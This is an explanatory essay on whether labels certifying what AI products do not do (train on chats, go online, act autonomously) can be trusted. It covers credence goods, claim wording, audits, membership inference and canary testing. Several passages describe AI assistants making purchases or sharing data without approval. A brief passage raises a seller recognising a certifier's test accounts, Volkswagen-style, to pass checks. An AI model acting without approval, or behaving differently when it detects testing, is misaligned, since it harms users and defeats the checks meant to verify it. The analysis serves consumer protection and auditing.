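# Labels that certify what an AI product cannot do, and whether consumers can trust them

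## What an absence label says and why buyers cannot check it

A shopper is choosing between two AI assistants. Both cost $20 a month, and both write decent emails when the shopper tries them for an evening. One has a small mark on its download page that reads "never trains on your data". Training means adjusting a model using large amounts of text, and this shopper, who wants to ask about a medical condition, would rather the developer didn't use that conversation to train its model. The mark could reasonably decide the purchase, but the shopper can't tell from an evening's use whether it is true.

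Such a mark is an absence label. It carries an absence claim, a statement that a product lacks a feature or does not do something. Three absence claims about AI products matter here: that the seller does not train on user data; that the product works fully offline, never connecting to the internet; and that the product takes no autonomous actions, meaning it makes no change outside the conversation unless the user has approved that change.

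Companies already compete on claims of this kind. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford review of chatbot privacy policies, cites Apple, which does not train its AI systems on user data, and Proton, which keeps no logs of chats. It also mentions Tinfoil, which runs models inside secure hardware so that outsiders can verify the service's privacy.

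### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson divided goods by when the buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a coat chosen for its colour, before paying, but can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, which has a quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Its example was the removal of an appendix, which is worthwhile only if the organ is diseased. The patient recovers either way and has to take the surgeon's word that the operation was needed. A seller who knows that the buyer will never find out has a reason to cheat.

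Few products belong wholly to one category. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) proposed applying the search and experience categories to attributes instead of whole goods. This suits an AI assistant, whose price is a search attribute and whose quality of email writing is an experience attribute.

Whether the seller trains on the user's chats is a very clear example of a credence attribute, a quality that buyers cannot check even after using the product. Training happens on the developer's computers, perhaps months after the conversation, and until then the assistant gives the same answers whether or not the chat has been selected for training.

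"Works offline" is an experience attribute, because a buyer can put a phone in airplane mode and see whether the assistant still answers. But "never connects" is a credence attribute for nearly everyone. An app could store the conversation and send it when the connection returns, and most buyers cannot read their own network traffic.

Users can detect some violations of the claim about autonomous actions but not others. Google warns in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that its assistant, Gemini, can make mistakes "like making purchases or sharing your data with third parties ...". An unwanted purchase appears on a card statement, but the user may find no trace of an unwanted data transfer.

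All three claims are also hard to verify because they are claims that something never happens. No number of days without a violation can prove such a claim, although one confirmed violation would disprove it. A buyer who uses an assistant for a year without noticing a problem learns something about how often it buys things unasked, but almost nothing about whether the claim about training is true, because a violation of that claim would not be visible to the buyer.

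A privacy setting doesn't let buyers check such a claim either. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, collects reports from users who had turned off ChatGPT's training switch and later found it on again. Other users said theirs had stayed off for years, and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, said it respects opt-outs. These reports are weak evidence about what happened and weaker evidence about why, but they do show how little users could inspect. Users could see whether the switch was on, but even a switch that stays off for years does not show them which conversations went into the next training run.

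### What the main assistants do with chats by default

The label matters more because most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training by default, as Barrett (2026) reported at the end of September in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. The details are in the companies' own terms, chiefly OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the Gemini notice, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers Claude, and Microsoft's privacy FAQ for Copilot. The table shows these terms as of August 2026, except for Copilot's, which date from December 2025.

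| Assistant | Chats on a personal account | What remains after the user says no | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | Any whole conversation the user rates with a thumbs up or down; full work environments in the coding tool Codex, which have their own switch | No training by default |
| Gemini | Google may train on them while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Feedback, together with the last 24 hours of chats; anonymised data that Google makes from chats to improve its services | Different terms may apply to work and school accounts |
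| Claude | Anthropic may train on them if the user chooses to allow it | Conversations flagged for safety review, which may train safety models; conversations the user rates | Separate commercial terms |
| Copilot | Microsoft trains on them unless the user opts out; it exempts minors and users in several countries | The opt-out can take up to 30 days to reach all systems | No training on chats from organisational accounts |

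Other assistants are less clear, or give the user less choice. Vonk (2026) reviewed the settings of five of them in *Which AI assistant?* and found that data retention is on by default in Perplexity and, for adults, in Gemini, and that Grok's maker does not state the default for its training switch. Whether Meta AI users can opt out depends on where they live. PolitiFact wrote in November 2025 that the chatbot's users cannot opt out, but Fortune (2025) had earlier reported that Meta was offering European users an opt-out.

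The range of user data that companies train on is growing too. Google said in July 2026 that it would train by default on photos and other things people upload through Search, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). A label that makes a promise about "your data" therefore has to cover more than chats.

Stricter data terms depend on having a business account rather than on paying, so a shopper who pays $20 a month for a personal plan does not get them. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists Free, Plus and Pro together as plans with data sharing on by default, and Vonk found no difference between free and paid personal plans at any of the five assistants. The Ohio Attorney General's *Consumer Advocate* tells residents to be especially careful with free versions and adds that "enterprise or paid versions" may come with stricter terms. That advice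 is sound for enterprise versions but misleading for paid personal plans.

The Stanford review is the most careful account of these practices. King and colleagues examined six developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) that by some estimates held nearly 90 percent of the US chatbot market. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links to sub-policies and help pages, and opened accounts to collect what a new user would see. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, and a second team member reviewed each coder's work. They concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default and that business customers are typically exempt, an arrangement they call a "two-tiered system".

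"Appear" is the right word because the evidence is uneven across the six companies. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training on chats. The researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface saying that Amazon may keep and review interactions to improve its services, "including AI models", and their summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified". Claude's default is even harder to establish. The review counts Anthropic, which changed its consumer terms in autumn 2025, among the companies that train by default, but Anthropic writes that it trains on chats if the user chooses to allow it. Vonk reports that the pricing page promises "none by default" and that new users must make a choice at sign-up, but that Anthropic has not published whether the switch on that screen starts on or off. A footnote in the Stanford paper describes the change in Anthropic's terms as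 the reverse of what the main text says. If a careful research team can confuse opting in with opting out, a label that relies on the phrase "by default" will confuse shoppers too.

A diligent buyer who skips the label and reads the privacy policy may still not learn what the company does. The reviewers needed six documents for ChatGPT, and in nearly every case they found practices in a sub-policy that the company had left out of its main one. Smaller companies often disclose less. Chen (2026), in *AI Privacy Gap Found in 63% of Free AI Tools Character*, relays a ranking by the website Cybernews in which 42 percent of 500 AI companies made no reference in their privacy policies to training on user data, and another 21 percent gave only vague explanations. A missing reference doesn't prove that a company trains on user data, but it gives the buyer no way to tell. Even a clear policy is the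 seller's own account of practices the buyer cannot see.

### Who does what in a label scheme

A label is supposed to put someone else's eyes where the buyer's cannot reach. Whether it does so depends on who stands behind it.

In a full scheme, the seller makes the product and applies for the mark. The scheme owner writes the label's rules and owns the mark, so it can license the mark to sellers and withdraw it. A test laboratory examines the product against the rules and reports its findings. The certifier uses that report to decide whether the product meets the rules, then grants or refuses the label. The regulator, a public authority outside the scheme, enforces the law against false claims whether or not a label is involved. One organisation may have several of these roles. For example, a scheme owner may do its own certifying, and a certifier may run its own laboratory.

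The Federal Trade Commission is the most important US regulator here and can enforce a company's published privacy promises. King and colleagues count three cases in which it made companies delete personal information they had used to train AI systems, along with the resulting algorithms. At the time of their review, the commission had brought no privacy action against a large chatbot developer.

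A self-declaration is a label the seller awards to its own product, with no outside check. The seller writes the rule, decides that the product meets it and prints the mark, and only the regulator is left to object. The label can still be true, as when a company that says it keeps chats out of training really does. But a self-declared badge and a certified one can look the same on a download page, so the shopper at the start of this section can't tell which one is on the screen. Certification isn't a guarantee either, since a certifier may do anything from reading the seller's answers on a form to inspecting the training pipeline.

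### Warranted trust and its four conditions

Researchers can fairly easily measure whether a label raises trust by showing some buyers the product with the label and others the product without it, then asking both groups how much they trust the seller. A higher score in the first group shows that the label persuades buyers, but a false label can persuade them just as well.

A label should produce warranted trust, which is trust in a true claim, based on evidence that would probably have looked different had the claim been false. For example, suppose that 100 assistants are on sale and 40 of them keep user data out of training. Under self-declaration, 36 of those 40 carry the badge, and so do 54 of the other 60, because the badge is free. The badge is then true for 36 of 90 products, or 40 percent, which is the same share a buyer would get by ignoring it and picking at random. If a certifier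 instead tests the products, and the label goes to the same 36 truthful sellers and only 6 of the others, it is true for 36 of 42 products, or about 86 percent.

A survey might well find that buyers trust the two badges equally. In the first market, a buyer who happens to choose one of the 36 honest products has a true belief, but the badge did nothing to make it true, and the buyer's trust is still unwarranted.

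Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a listener needs this sort of evidence. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker rejects the thesis that a hearer may assume a speaker is trustworthy, without evidence, unless special circumstances suggest otherwise. Even someone who accepts that thesis for everyday conversation should hesitate over an absence label, because its issuer profits from being believed and buyers cannot check the claim, which is a fair example of special circumstances.

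For a label on an AI product to earn warranted trust, four conditions have to hold.

1. The claim can be tested. Some procedure must exist whose result would differ between a product that keeps the promise and one that breaks it. "Respects your privacy" fails at once, because no observation would settle it.

2. Someone tests it. A claim that a laboratory could check, but that nobody does check, leaves the buyer with the seller's word.

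3. Cheating costs more than it gains. If a cheating seller faces a 5 percent chance of exposure, the loss on exposure has to be more than 20 times the gain before honesty pays. A fine that sounds large can fall well short of that when detection is rare.

4. Buyers understand the claim as the label means it. A shopper may take "never trains on your data" to mean that nobody else will read the conversation. The two promises are separate. Microsoft lets Copilot users opt out of training but offers no opt-out from human review, and Google may show chats to reviewers for safety purposes even when the user has turned Keep Activity off. A "never trains" label on either service could be accurate in every word and still give the shopper with the medical question the wrong idea about who might see it.

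## Wording the claim so that it can be tested

"Never trains on your data" may mean that the company does not train on chats now, that it promises not to do so later, or that it cannot do so because a technical barrier (hardware, permissions or code) prevents it. Most shoppers probably won't notice the difference, but a certifier needs different evidence for each meaning.

### Does not, will not and cannot

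To support a "does not" claim, a certifier has to examine what the product did over a stated period. An offline claim requires records of network traffic, and a training claim requires records of the data used in each training run. The finding holds only for the version and months examined. It can go out of date quickly because a company may change its terms at any time, as Anthropic did in autumn 2025.

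A "will not" claim is about the future, so no test today can confirm it. A certifier can only examine what binds the seller: whether the promise is in the contract, whether it would survive a sale of the company, how much notice the seller must give before changing it, and what the seller would lose by breaking it. These are evidence of the seller's incentives, which change when a company runs short of money or training data.

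A "cannot" claim requires evidence about how the product is built. The certifier inspects the barrier that prevents the behavior, then tries to get past it. A computer with no network hardware cannot send a conversation anywhere, whatever software it runs. Most barriers are easier to remove. A phone's operating system can deny an app access to the network, for example, but the developer may be able to request access in the next update. A "cannot" claim should therefore state which version it covers and who could remove the barrier. If the seller could soon remove it, the claim amounts to "does not" plus "will not", although removing a barrier tends to leave a trace that an inspector can find.

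The verb a label can use depends on the claim. An app that runs entirely on the user's phone can qualify for "cannot connect". A developer that receives readable chats on its own servers can nearly always copy them into a training set, so "cannot train" will rarely be true of an ordinary cloud assistant. The most its seller can honestly say is "does not and will not".

For autonomous actions, the right verb depends on whether the approval step is in the model's instructions or in separate code. A model that has only been instructed to ask before buying something will usually ask, and testers can measure how often it fails to. If separate code blocks every purchase until the user presses a button, testers can inspect that barrier.

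### What "private" can leave out

Some popular words, such as "private", are too vague to test whichever of these verbs is used with them. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, hoping to sue on behalf of many other users. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are. Whether OpenAI misled anyone is for the court to decide.

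The practice is better documented than the deception. Using leaked documents and real prompts, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026) adds in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes past uses of the chatbot and where in the world the user may live.

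OpenAI's help page on consumer data lists four reasons why its staff and outside providers may look at a user's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out of only the last. OpenAI also states there that it does not share conversations with advertisers. A ChatGPT conversation is therefore private from advertisers, but some OpenAI staff and contractors may read it, which the plaintiffs seem not to have expected. Testing can't settle which meaning of "private" is right, so a label should drop the word and state who may read the chats, and why.

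It also matters which companies the claim covers. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) describes a separate lawsuit, filed in May, whose plaintiff alleges that tracking code inside ChatGPT sent users' queries and identifiers to Meta and Google. Even if a court found that this had happened, the sentence "OpenAI does not train on your chats" could still be true, because it doesn't cover what the other two companies did with them.

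### No training on user data

A testable claim must specify whose data it covers, which acts it rules out, which companies it binds, what period it applies to and what exceptions it allows.

"Your data" should cover prompts, the assistant's replies, uploaded files, voice recordings and anything the assistant fetches from a connected account. Companies define this differently. Anthropic, for example, excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive from the data it may train on, unless the user copies it into the chat. The definition should also cover chats that the company has rewritten or stripped of names, since a buyer can't judge whether a medical question is still recognisable afterwards. It can exclude simple counts, such as the number of messages sent each day.

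As for the acts, there are five decisions to make.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, should count as training. Otherwise a seller could build its main model without user chats, fine-tune it on them and keep the label. Training the small models that companies use as abuse filters should count too. This would exclude Claude, because Anthropic makes an exception for flagged conversations. A scheme that allows this exception should not use the word "never" on its label, even if that seems harsh on a practice meant to catch misuse.

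Evaluation is a harder case. Scoring a finished model's answers to saved chats changes nothing inside the model, but the developer may then release whichever version scored best, so the chats still influence the product. OpenAI lists evaluation and training as separate uses of the data that business customers choose to share, and a seller could truthfully deny one while doing the other. The label should rule out both. This would also make the certifier's job easier, because copying a chat out of the live service for model development would be a breach, whatever the developers did with it.

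Whether the label allows human review should depend on the purpose of the review. When a contractor rates a reply to improve the model, the rating becomes training material, so the label should forbid it. An employee who reads a chat to investigate abuse or answer a support request isn't changing any model, so the label can allow that, as long as the seller prints the exception beside the claim.

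Rating an answer can override a user's earlier opt-out. A user who presses thumbs down probably means only that the answer was bad, and may not expect that Anthropic can store the whole conversation for up to five years. Under the label, the button should record only the vote, unless a second screen shows the user what the company would receive and the user agrees to send it.

The claim has to cover the seller's outside vendors, including those the buyer has never heard of. Many AI apps pass each message to a model that another company runs, and OpenAI may send portions of users' content to service providers for annotation.

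The period needs as much care as the acts. An opt-out at OpenAI applies to new conversations, which leaves the older ones available for training. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them from the account. A claim that ended when the user closed the account would therefore end too early. With all this settled, the slogan becomes something like this:

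> Since 1 January 2027, neither the seller nor any company that receives content from this product has used that content, in original or altered form, to train, fine-tune or evaluate an AI model. None of them will do so while it holds a copy. People may read chats only to investigate abuse or security incidents, fix faults, give support or meet a legal duty. The only exception to the ban on training is feedback that the user has seen in full and agreed to send.

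This paragraph is too clumsy for a download page, but a certifier could check it against a company's data logs and answer yes or no. It also separates the record of past conduct from the promise about future conduct, so that readers don't mistake a clean audit for proof of both.

### Offline operation and autonomous actions

"Works offline" is the easiest of these slogans to satisfy and probably the easiest to misread, because a product that works offline can still upload data later. For buyers who want secrecy, the label should state directly what data leaves the device.

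Most of the effort in wording the claim goes into the exceptions. Apps commonly connect to check a licence, download an update or report a crash, and their developers may not think of this as "connecting". A crash report can contain part of the conversation that was on screen when the app failed, and if the report is encrypted, an outside tester may not be able to tell. It is simpler to allow no exceptions after installation and let the phone's app store handle updates. The claim must also cover any code from other companies built into the app, such as advertising or analytics tools. Usable wording would be: "After installation, version 3.2 of this app, including all third-party code in it, sends no data from the device by any route. The operating system denies it network access." The second sentence names the barrier, so the certifier knows what to inspect.

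For autonomous actions, a scheme owner has to define both "action" and "approval". Sending an email, buying something, deleting a file and changing a calendar entry are all actions. Opening a web page is a less obvious case, but it sends a request to someone else's computer, and the address can contain the user's information. The definition of an action should therefore include any transfer of user data to a third party that the user has not already approved.

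Sellers have the most room to stretch the claim in what they count as approval. A user who types "sort out my trip to Lisbon" hasn't approved the hotel that the assistant then books unless she has seen the hotel and the price. Supervision isn't approval either. Google tells Gemini users to watch its web browsing and tasks closely "and interrupt if needed", which describes an assistant that acts until somebody stops it. Google also warns that Gemini can activate by accident, for example on a noise that resembles its wake phrase, so a scheme should not accept a stray sound as consent. The claim might read: "This assistant sends, buys, posts, edits, deletes or shares nothing outside the conversation until the user has seen that specific change and pressed Approve. Each approval covers one change." To allow repeating tasks, such as a weekly grocery order, a scheme would have to list them as an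 exception and cap their spending.

### Why a clean test cannot prove absence

If a laboratory runs an assistant through 300 sessions and sees no unapproved action, the result puts an upper limit on how often the product takes such actions, but doesn't show that it never does.

Let p be the share of sessions in which the product fails, and assume that sessions are independent. The chance of n clean sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the largest failure rate compatible with a clean run is the p for which this chance equals 5 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

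For 300 clean sessions, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 percent. A product that failed in 1 percent of sessions would still pass the test about one time in 20. Once on sale, it would fail 10,000 times in every million sessions. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the laboratory would need three million clean sessions, which would take nearly six years at one a minute on a single machine.

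The rule fits autonomous actions fairly well, because each session is a new chance for the model to go wrong. It fits training poorly. A developer can move millions of chats into a training set with a single decision, so 300 conversations from test accounts are closer to one trial than to 300.

Even for autonomous actions, the rule works only if the tests resemble real use. Testers tend to write short, tidy requests, while customers connect their real inboxes and leave the assistant running for hours. If 2 percent of real sessions are very long and the assistant oversteps in half of those, it fails in 1 percent of all sessions. A laboratory that runs only short sessions could test for years without seeing a failure.

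Testing a claim also relies on the product behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. US regulators announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The cars would have kept passing laboratory tests of the same kind. An AI company could cheat more easily than a carmaker, because its service runs on its own computers and it may be able to recognise a certifier's account by the email address or payment card. A technical barrier is therefore stronger evidence than a long run of clean tests, because an inspector can examine it directly instead of inferring it from behaviour that the seller controls.

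### Absence with a number attached

Food regulators faced the same problem because no test can prove that a food contains zero gluten, so they set a measurable limit instead. In the United States, a food labelled "gluten-free" must contain less than 20 parts per million of gluten, and the European Union's limit is also 20 parts per million. Laboratories can measure gluten reliably down to about that level, and most people with coeliac disease can tolerate such small traces.

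A label for AI agents could copy this and certify, for example, fewer than one unapproved action in 10,000 sessions. Supporting that claim would take 30,000 sessions with no unapproved actions. However, twenty parts per million of gluten is harmless to most coeliac patients, whereas even a single unapproved bank transfer can be harmful. A threshold seems reasonable for errors that the user can undo, such as a misfiled calendar entry, but the scheme should require a barrier for payments and data transfers.

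The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), or Green Guides, contain a more general test. They cover only environmental claims and aren't binding, but they explain how the commission interprets a ban on deceptive practices that also applies to AI sellers. Under section 260.9, a seller may call a product free of a substance it contains if the amount is no more than an acknowledged trace contaminant or background level, that amount doesn't cause the harm people associate with the substance, and nobody added it on purpose. In one of the commission's examples, it is not deceptive to sell insulation as "formaldehyde free" when it gives off a little formaldehyde, but less than outdoor air typically contains.

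These conditions also apply well to training data. If a user posts a conversation on a public website and a developer later collects that page along with much of the rest of the web, the conversation is something like background contamination. A company that samples even one chat in 10,000 for training does not meet the conditions, because it added the data on purpose.

### True claims that mislead

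A claim can pass every test and still deceive buyers. Under the same section of the Green Guides, a truthful "free-of" claim may be deceptive if the product contains something else with the same or a similar risk. The Federal Trade Commission gives the example of T-shirts from a "chlorine-free bleaching process" that still releases a significant amount of the harmful by-products people associate with chlorine. Similarly, an AI company could have contractors rewrite users' chats as fictional dialogues and then train on those. The claim "We never train on your conversations" might be literally true, but users' secrets would face much the same risk.

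A truthful claim that a product lacks something may also deceive if that kind of product was never associated with it. A translation app with no payment function could advertise that it "never makes purchases", and shoppers might conclude that rival translation apps do.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 655/2013* (2013) prohibits cosmetics claims that present mere compliance with minimum legal requirements as a specific benefit. The accompanying guidance on "free from" claims, which is not binding, rejects "free from corticosteroids" because EU law already bans corticosteroids in cosmetics. It also discourages "free from parabens" because some parabens are legal and safe and the claim disparages them. By the same reasoning, if a country prohibited training on children's chats, a seller there should not be able to present its compliance as a special feature.

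Under both systems, a claim means what its readers understand it to mean. The regulation refers to an average end user who is reasonably well-informed and observant, and the Federal Trade Commission expects a seller to have support for every reasonable interpretation of its words. That standard is hard to meet for "never trains on your data" because buyers may read so much into it. A certifier's approval does not relieve the seller of this duty.

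Using a symbol instead of words doesn't solve the problem. According to the commission, a seal that doesn't show what it is for will probably suggest a broad benefit that the seller can't support. In its example, a globe marked "EarthSmart" misleads when the certifier has checked only chemical emissions during use, and adding "for reduced chemical emissions during product usage" fixes it. An AI mark that reads "Privacy Certified" has the same fault, and "Certified: no training on your chats" is much safer. The commission accepts a web link for further detail only if the label is not misleading without it. The list of vendors can therefore go on a linked page, but the disclosure that staff may read the chats belongs on the mark itself.

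## Checking that user data is not used for training

Even when a claim is well worded, a certifier still has to check that it is true. The easiest check is to read the seller's documents, but this proves little. The most demanding is to have the seller build the service so that it never holds users' chats in readable form.

### Reading policies and contracts

A company's written policy can be reason enough to refuse its product a "never trains" label. Anthropic's, for example, rules Claude out because it makes an exception that allows training on flagged conversations. But a policy that promises no training is little proof that the company doesn't train on user data, because a company can publish that promise and break it.

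Contracts are somewhat better evidence, since a seller can lose money by breaking them. The certifier should read the seller's contracts with the company that supplies its model and with any firm that rates its answers. These contracts should forbid training on user data, set a date for deletion and give someone the right to inspect. Even so, a company may not do what it promised. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that some AI services ignored "zero data retention" settings, which are supposed to stop a provider from storing prompts. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have faced public disputes over what customer data their systems accessed and kept.

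Developers' documents tend to be particularly vague about training. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers make "general and unverifiable claims" about their training data, especially about fine-tuning. Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models trained on licensed data, also relies largely on developers' written accounts. A certifier that reads only documents will miss most sellers who lie in them, though it will catch careless ones.

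### Auditing data pipelines and access logs

An auditor with access to the company's systems can start with a model that is on sale, get the list of training runs behind it and the datasets each run read, and trace samples of those datasets to their sources. The auditor can also start with some stored chats and use the access logs to find every person and program that opened or copied them. The first method misses any dataset the company left off the list, and the second misses any copying the company didn't log.

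Checking a random sample can also miss many chats. Suppose the auditor traces 1,000 randomly chosen training documents and finds no chats. By the rule of three, chats could still make up to 0.3 percent of the dataset, or 30 million chats in a dataset of ten billion documents. A computer search of the whole dataset is better, although it will miss chats that the company has rewritten.

The audit also has to cover the right systems. If contractors like those Cox described rate replies on an outside firm's platform, an auditor who looks only at the main training computers could miss the ratings.

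Companies often buy a controls audit, a narrower product in which accountants test whether a company follows its own procedures. Apple commissioned one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its larger AI models. According to Apple's SOC 3 report (2026), the auditor found that the controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026 and gave "reasonable assurance" that Apple had met its commitments. The opinion covers only how Apple checks new servers and issues their certificates. The auditor didn't test physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the servers, and gave no opinion on the integrity of the AI services. It wrote the report for Apple, some security researchers and business customers, and stated that other readers "may not rely on" its work.

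Because of that last restriction, an iPhone owner may read the opinion but gets no assurance from the auditor. VPN companies commission comparable audits of their "no-logs" claims. The owner of a label scheme should require an audit in which the auditor accepts responsibility to ordinary buyers, which will probably cost more.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. It examines the model itself, so it doesn't depend on the company's records as an auditor does. It works because models tend to handle text they were trained on slightly differently from other text. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the test in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They trained their own models to recognise the difference, then showed that the test could identify training records from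 models built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon.

For a chatbot, a typical test has five steps.

1. The tester runs a suspect chat through the model and records how much probability the model gave to each word before seeing it. The average surprise is the model's "loss" on the chat, and a low loss means that the model predicted the text well.

2. The tester runs the same chat through a reference model that did not train on it. Any model will predict "thank you for your help" easily, so a low loss alone means little.

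3. The tester scores the chat by how much better the suspect model did than the reference model.

4. The tester scores many chats that are known to be outside the training data and sets a threshold that only a few of them pass, say 1 percent. That percentage is the false-positive rate.

5. If the suspect chat passes the threshold, the tester concludes that the model trained on it.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that early tests often wrongly flagged text as training data because they didn't correct for how easy the text was to predict. The most precise method, from 2022, makes this correction by training hundreds of extra models for comparison, which hardly anyone could afford to do for a large chatbot.

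Recent tests are better but still miss most training records. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) beat earlier methods across eleven datasets. On one of them, it identified 19.8 percent of the training records at a 1 percent false-positive rate, compared with 9.4 percent for the next best method. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) focuses on the words that are hardest for a model to predict. It identified 12.42 percent of training records at the same false-positive rate on Llama 3.1 8B.

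A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a company didn't train on a chat. If the 19.8 percent test were applied to 1,000 chats that a company trained on and 1,000 that it didn't, it would clear 802 of the first group and 990 of the second. If a chat is equally likely to have come from either group, a negative result lowers the chance that the company trained on it from 50 percent to 45. A positive result raises it to 95 percent, because the test flags 198 chats from the first group and only 10 from the second.

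Testing many chats at once would make either result more convincing, but only if the test's true-positive and false-positive rates hold for the model in question. Those rates come from experiments in which researchers knew which records the model had trained on. Nobody outside the company knows that about a commercial chatbot. If the real false-positive rate were 20 percent, the test would flag chats that were not used for training as often as chats that were.

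*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is no general way to measure the false-positive rate of a test for whether a model was trained on a particular chat. A tester would have to train the same model again without that chat, preferably many times, and count how often the test still flagged it. Outsiders don't have the data or the training method, and even with both, retraining would be prohibitively expensive.

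As an easier substitute, a tester could calibrate the test on text written after the model's training ended, which the model can't have seen. But newer text mentions newer events, so it may be harder for the model to predict for that reason alone. Choosing text from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem, but then the test works only for records from those few weeks, and companies sometimes add later data without moving the official cutoff.

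Another idea is to test whether a model rates a published text as more likely than an unpublished draft. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still rate "Harry Potter" as more likely, because Wikipedia mentions him so often. A company that had carefully removed the books from its training data would then fail the test.

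This last problem affects private chats less because they aren't the subject of encyclopedia articles, though they do contain pasted articles and very common questions. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag records that closely resemble a training record as well as the record itself. An accused company could reply, for example, that a different user, who had agreed to training, described the same symptoms in much the same words. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) studies how a model's owner can answer such accusations. A certifier that withdrew a label over a flagged chat would probably face this defence and might well lose the dispute.

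### Canary records

The certifier can avoid the argument about false positives by planting canaries, which are unique made-up records, in a service and checking whether a later model has learned them. Zhang and colleagues recommend canaries as one of three sound ways to prove that a model was trained on particular data. The other two are watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text, and getting the model to reproduce long passages word for word.

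Suppose the certifier makes lists of 100 first names, 100 towns and 100 animals. Together they give a million sentences of the form "my cousin Odile in Tarbes keeps a heron". The certifier picks one sentence at random, types it into a chat and tells nobody. When the next model comes out, the certifier measures the model's loss on all million sentences and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the planted sentence had no influence on the model, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of reaching the top 100 is at most 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000. With N possible sentences and a cutoff rank of r, the false-positive rate is at most r/N.

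This bound holds whatever else the model trained on, so the certifier doesn't need to see the training set. But the draw must be truly random, and the sentence must be kept out of public sources such as websites, where the model could learn it. The certifier also needs the model's word probabilities, which the scheme's rules can require the seller to provide.

A test that uses many canaries needs a strict cutoff for each one. If each of 100 canaries has a 1 percent false-positive rate, a test of an honest seller would give at least one false alarm 63 percent of the time. With a rate of 1 in 10,000 per canary, that chance falls to about 1 percent.

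How many canaries would catch a cheat? Let s be the share of chats that the firm trains on, and d the chance that the test detects a canary the firm did train on. Each canary then exposes the firm with probability sd. With k canaries, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − sd)ᵏ

If the firm trains on a tenth of all chats, each canary has a 10 percent chance of being trained on. If a test then has a 30 percent chance of detecting it (d = 0.3), each canary has a 3 percent chance of revealing the training, and the chance that at least one of 100 canaries does so is about 95 percent. If the firm trains on only one chat in 100, that chance falls to about 26 percent.

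| Share of chats trained on (s) | Chance of detecting a learned canary (d) | Exposure with 100 canaries | Canaries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 95% | about 100 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 26% | about 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 26% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 3% | about 10,000 |

The value of d matters as much as the firm's behaviour, and 0.3 is an assumption. The true value will depend on the model, how often the canary recurs in the training data, and how the firm processes chats before training. A filter that removes personal information could delete Odile and Tarbes, and the certifier would then be looking for a sentence that the model was never trained on. A scheme owner should therefore measure d before relying on canaries, for example by asking a cooperative developer to train on known canaries and counting how many the test finds. The result may not apply to another company's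 model.

The formula also assumes that the firm picks chats independently. If it picks whole accounts instead, 100 canaries in a single account count as only one trial, and a firm that uses a tenth of its accounts will escape detection at least 90 percent of the time. The certifier should therefore spread its canaries over many accounts. It should also vary the length and subject of the chats, because a firm may want only long coding sessions.

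Ten thousand canaries is a realistic number. Moore, a security researcher writing for the firm Dragos, planted about two million fake secrets in prompts between July and November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Each secret, such as a password or the key to an empty cloud account, went into one prompt to one provider. Moore controlled the systems that the secrets pointed to, so any attempt to use one showed which provider it had leaked from. The project exposed three breached providers.

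Moore's canaries detect leaks, because they go off when somebody uses a stolen secret. They can't detect training, because a company could train on every prompt without setting one off. An alert doesn't prove training either, since a thief could set one off at a company that trains on nothing. Still, the project shows that planting records on this scale is practical.

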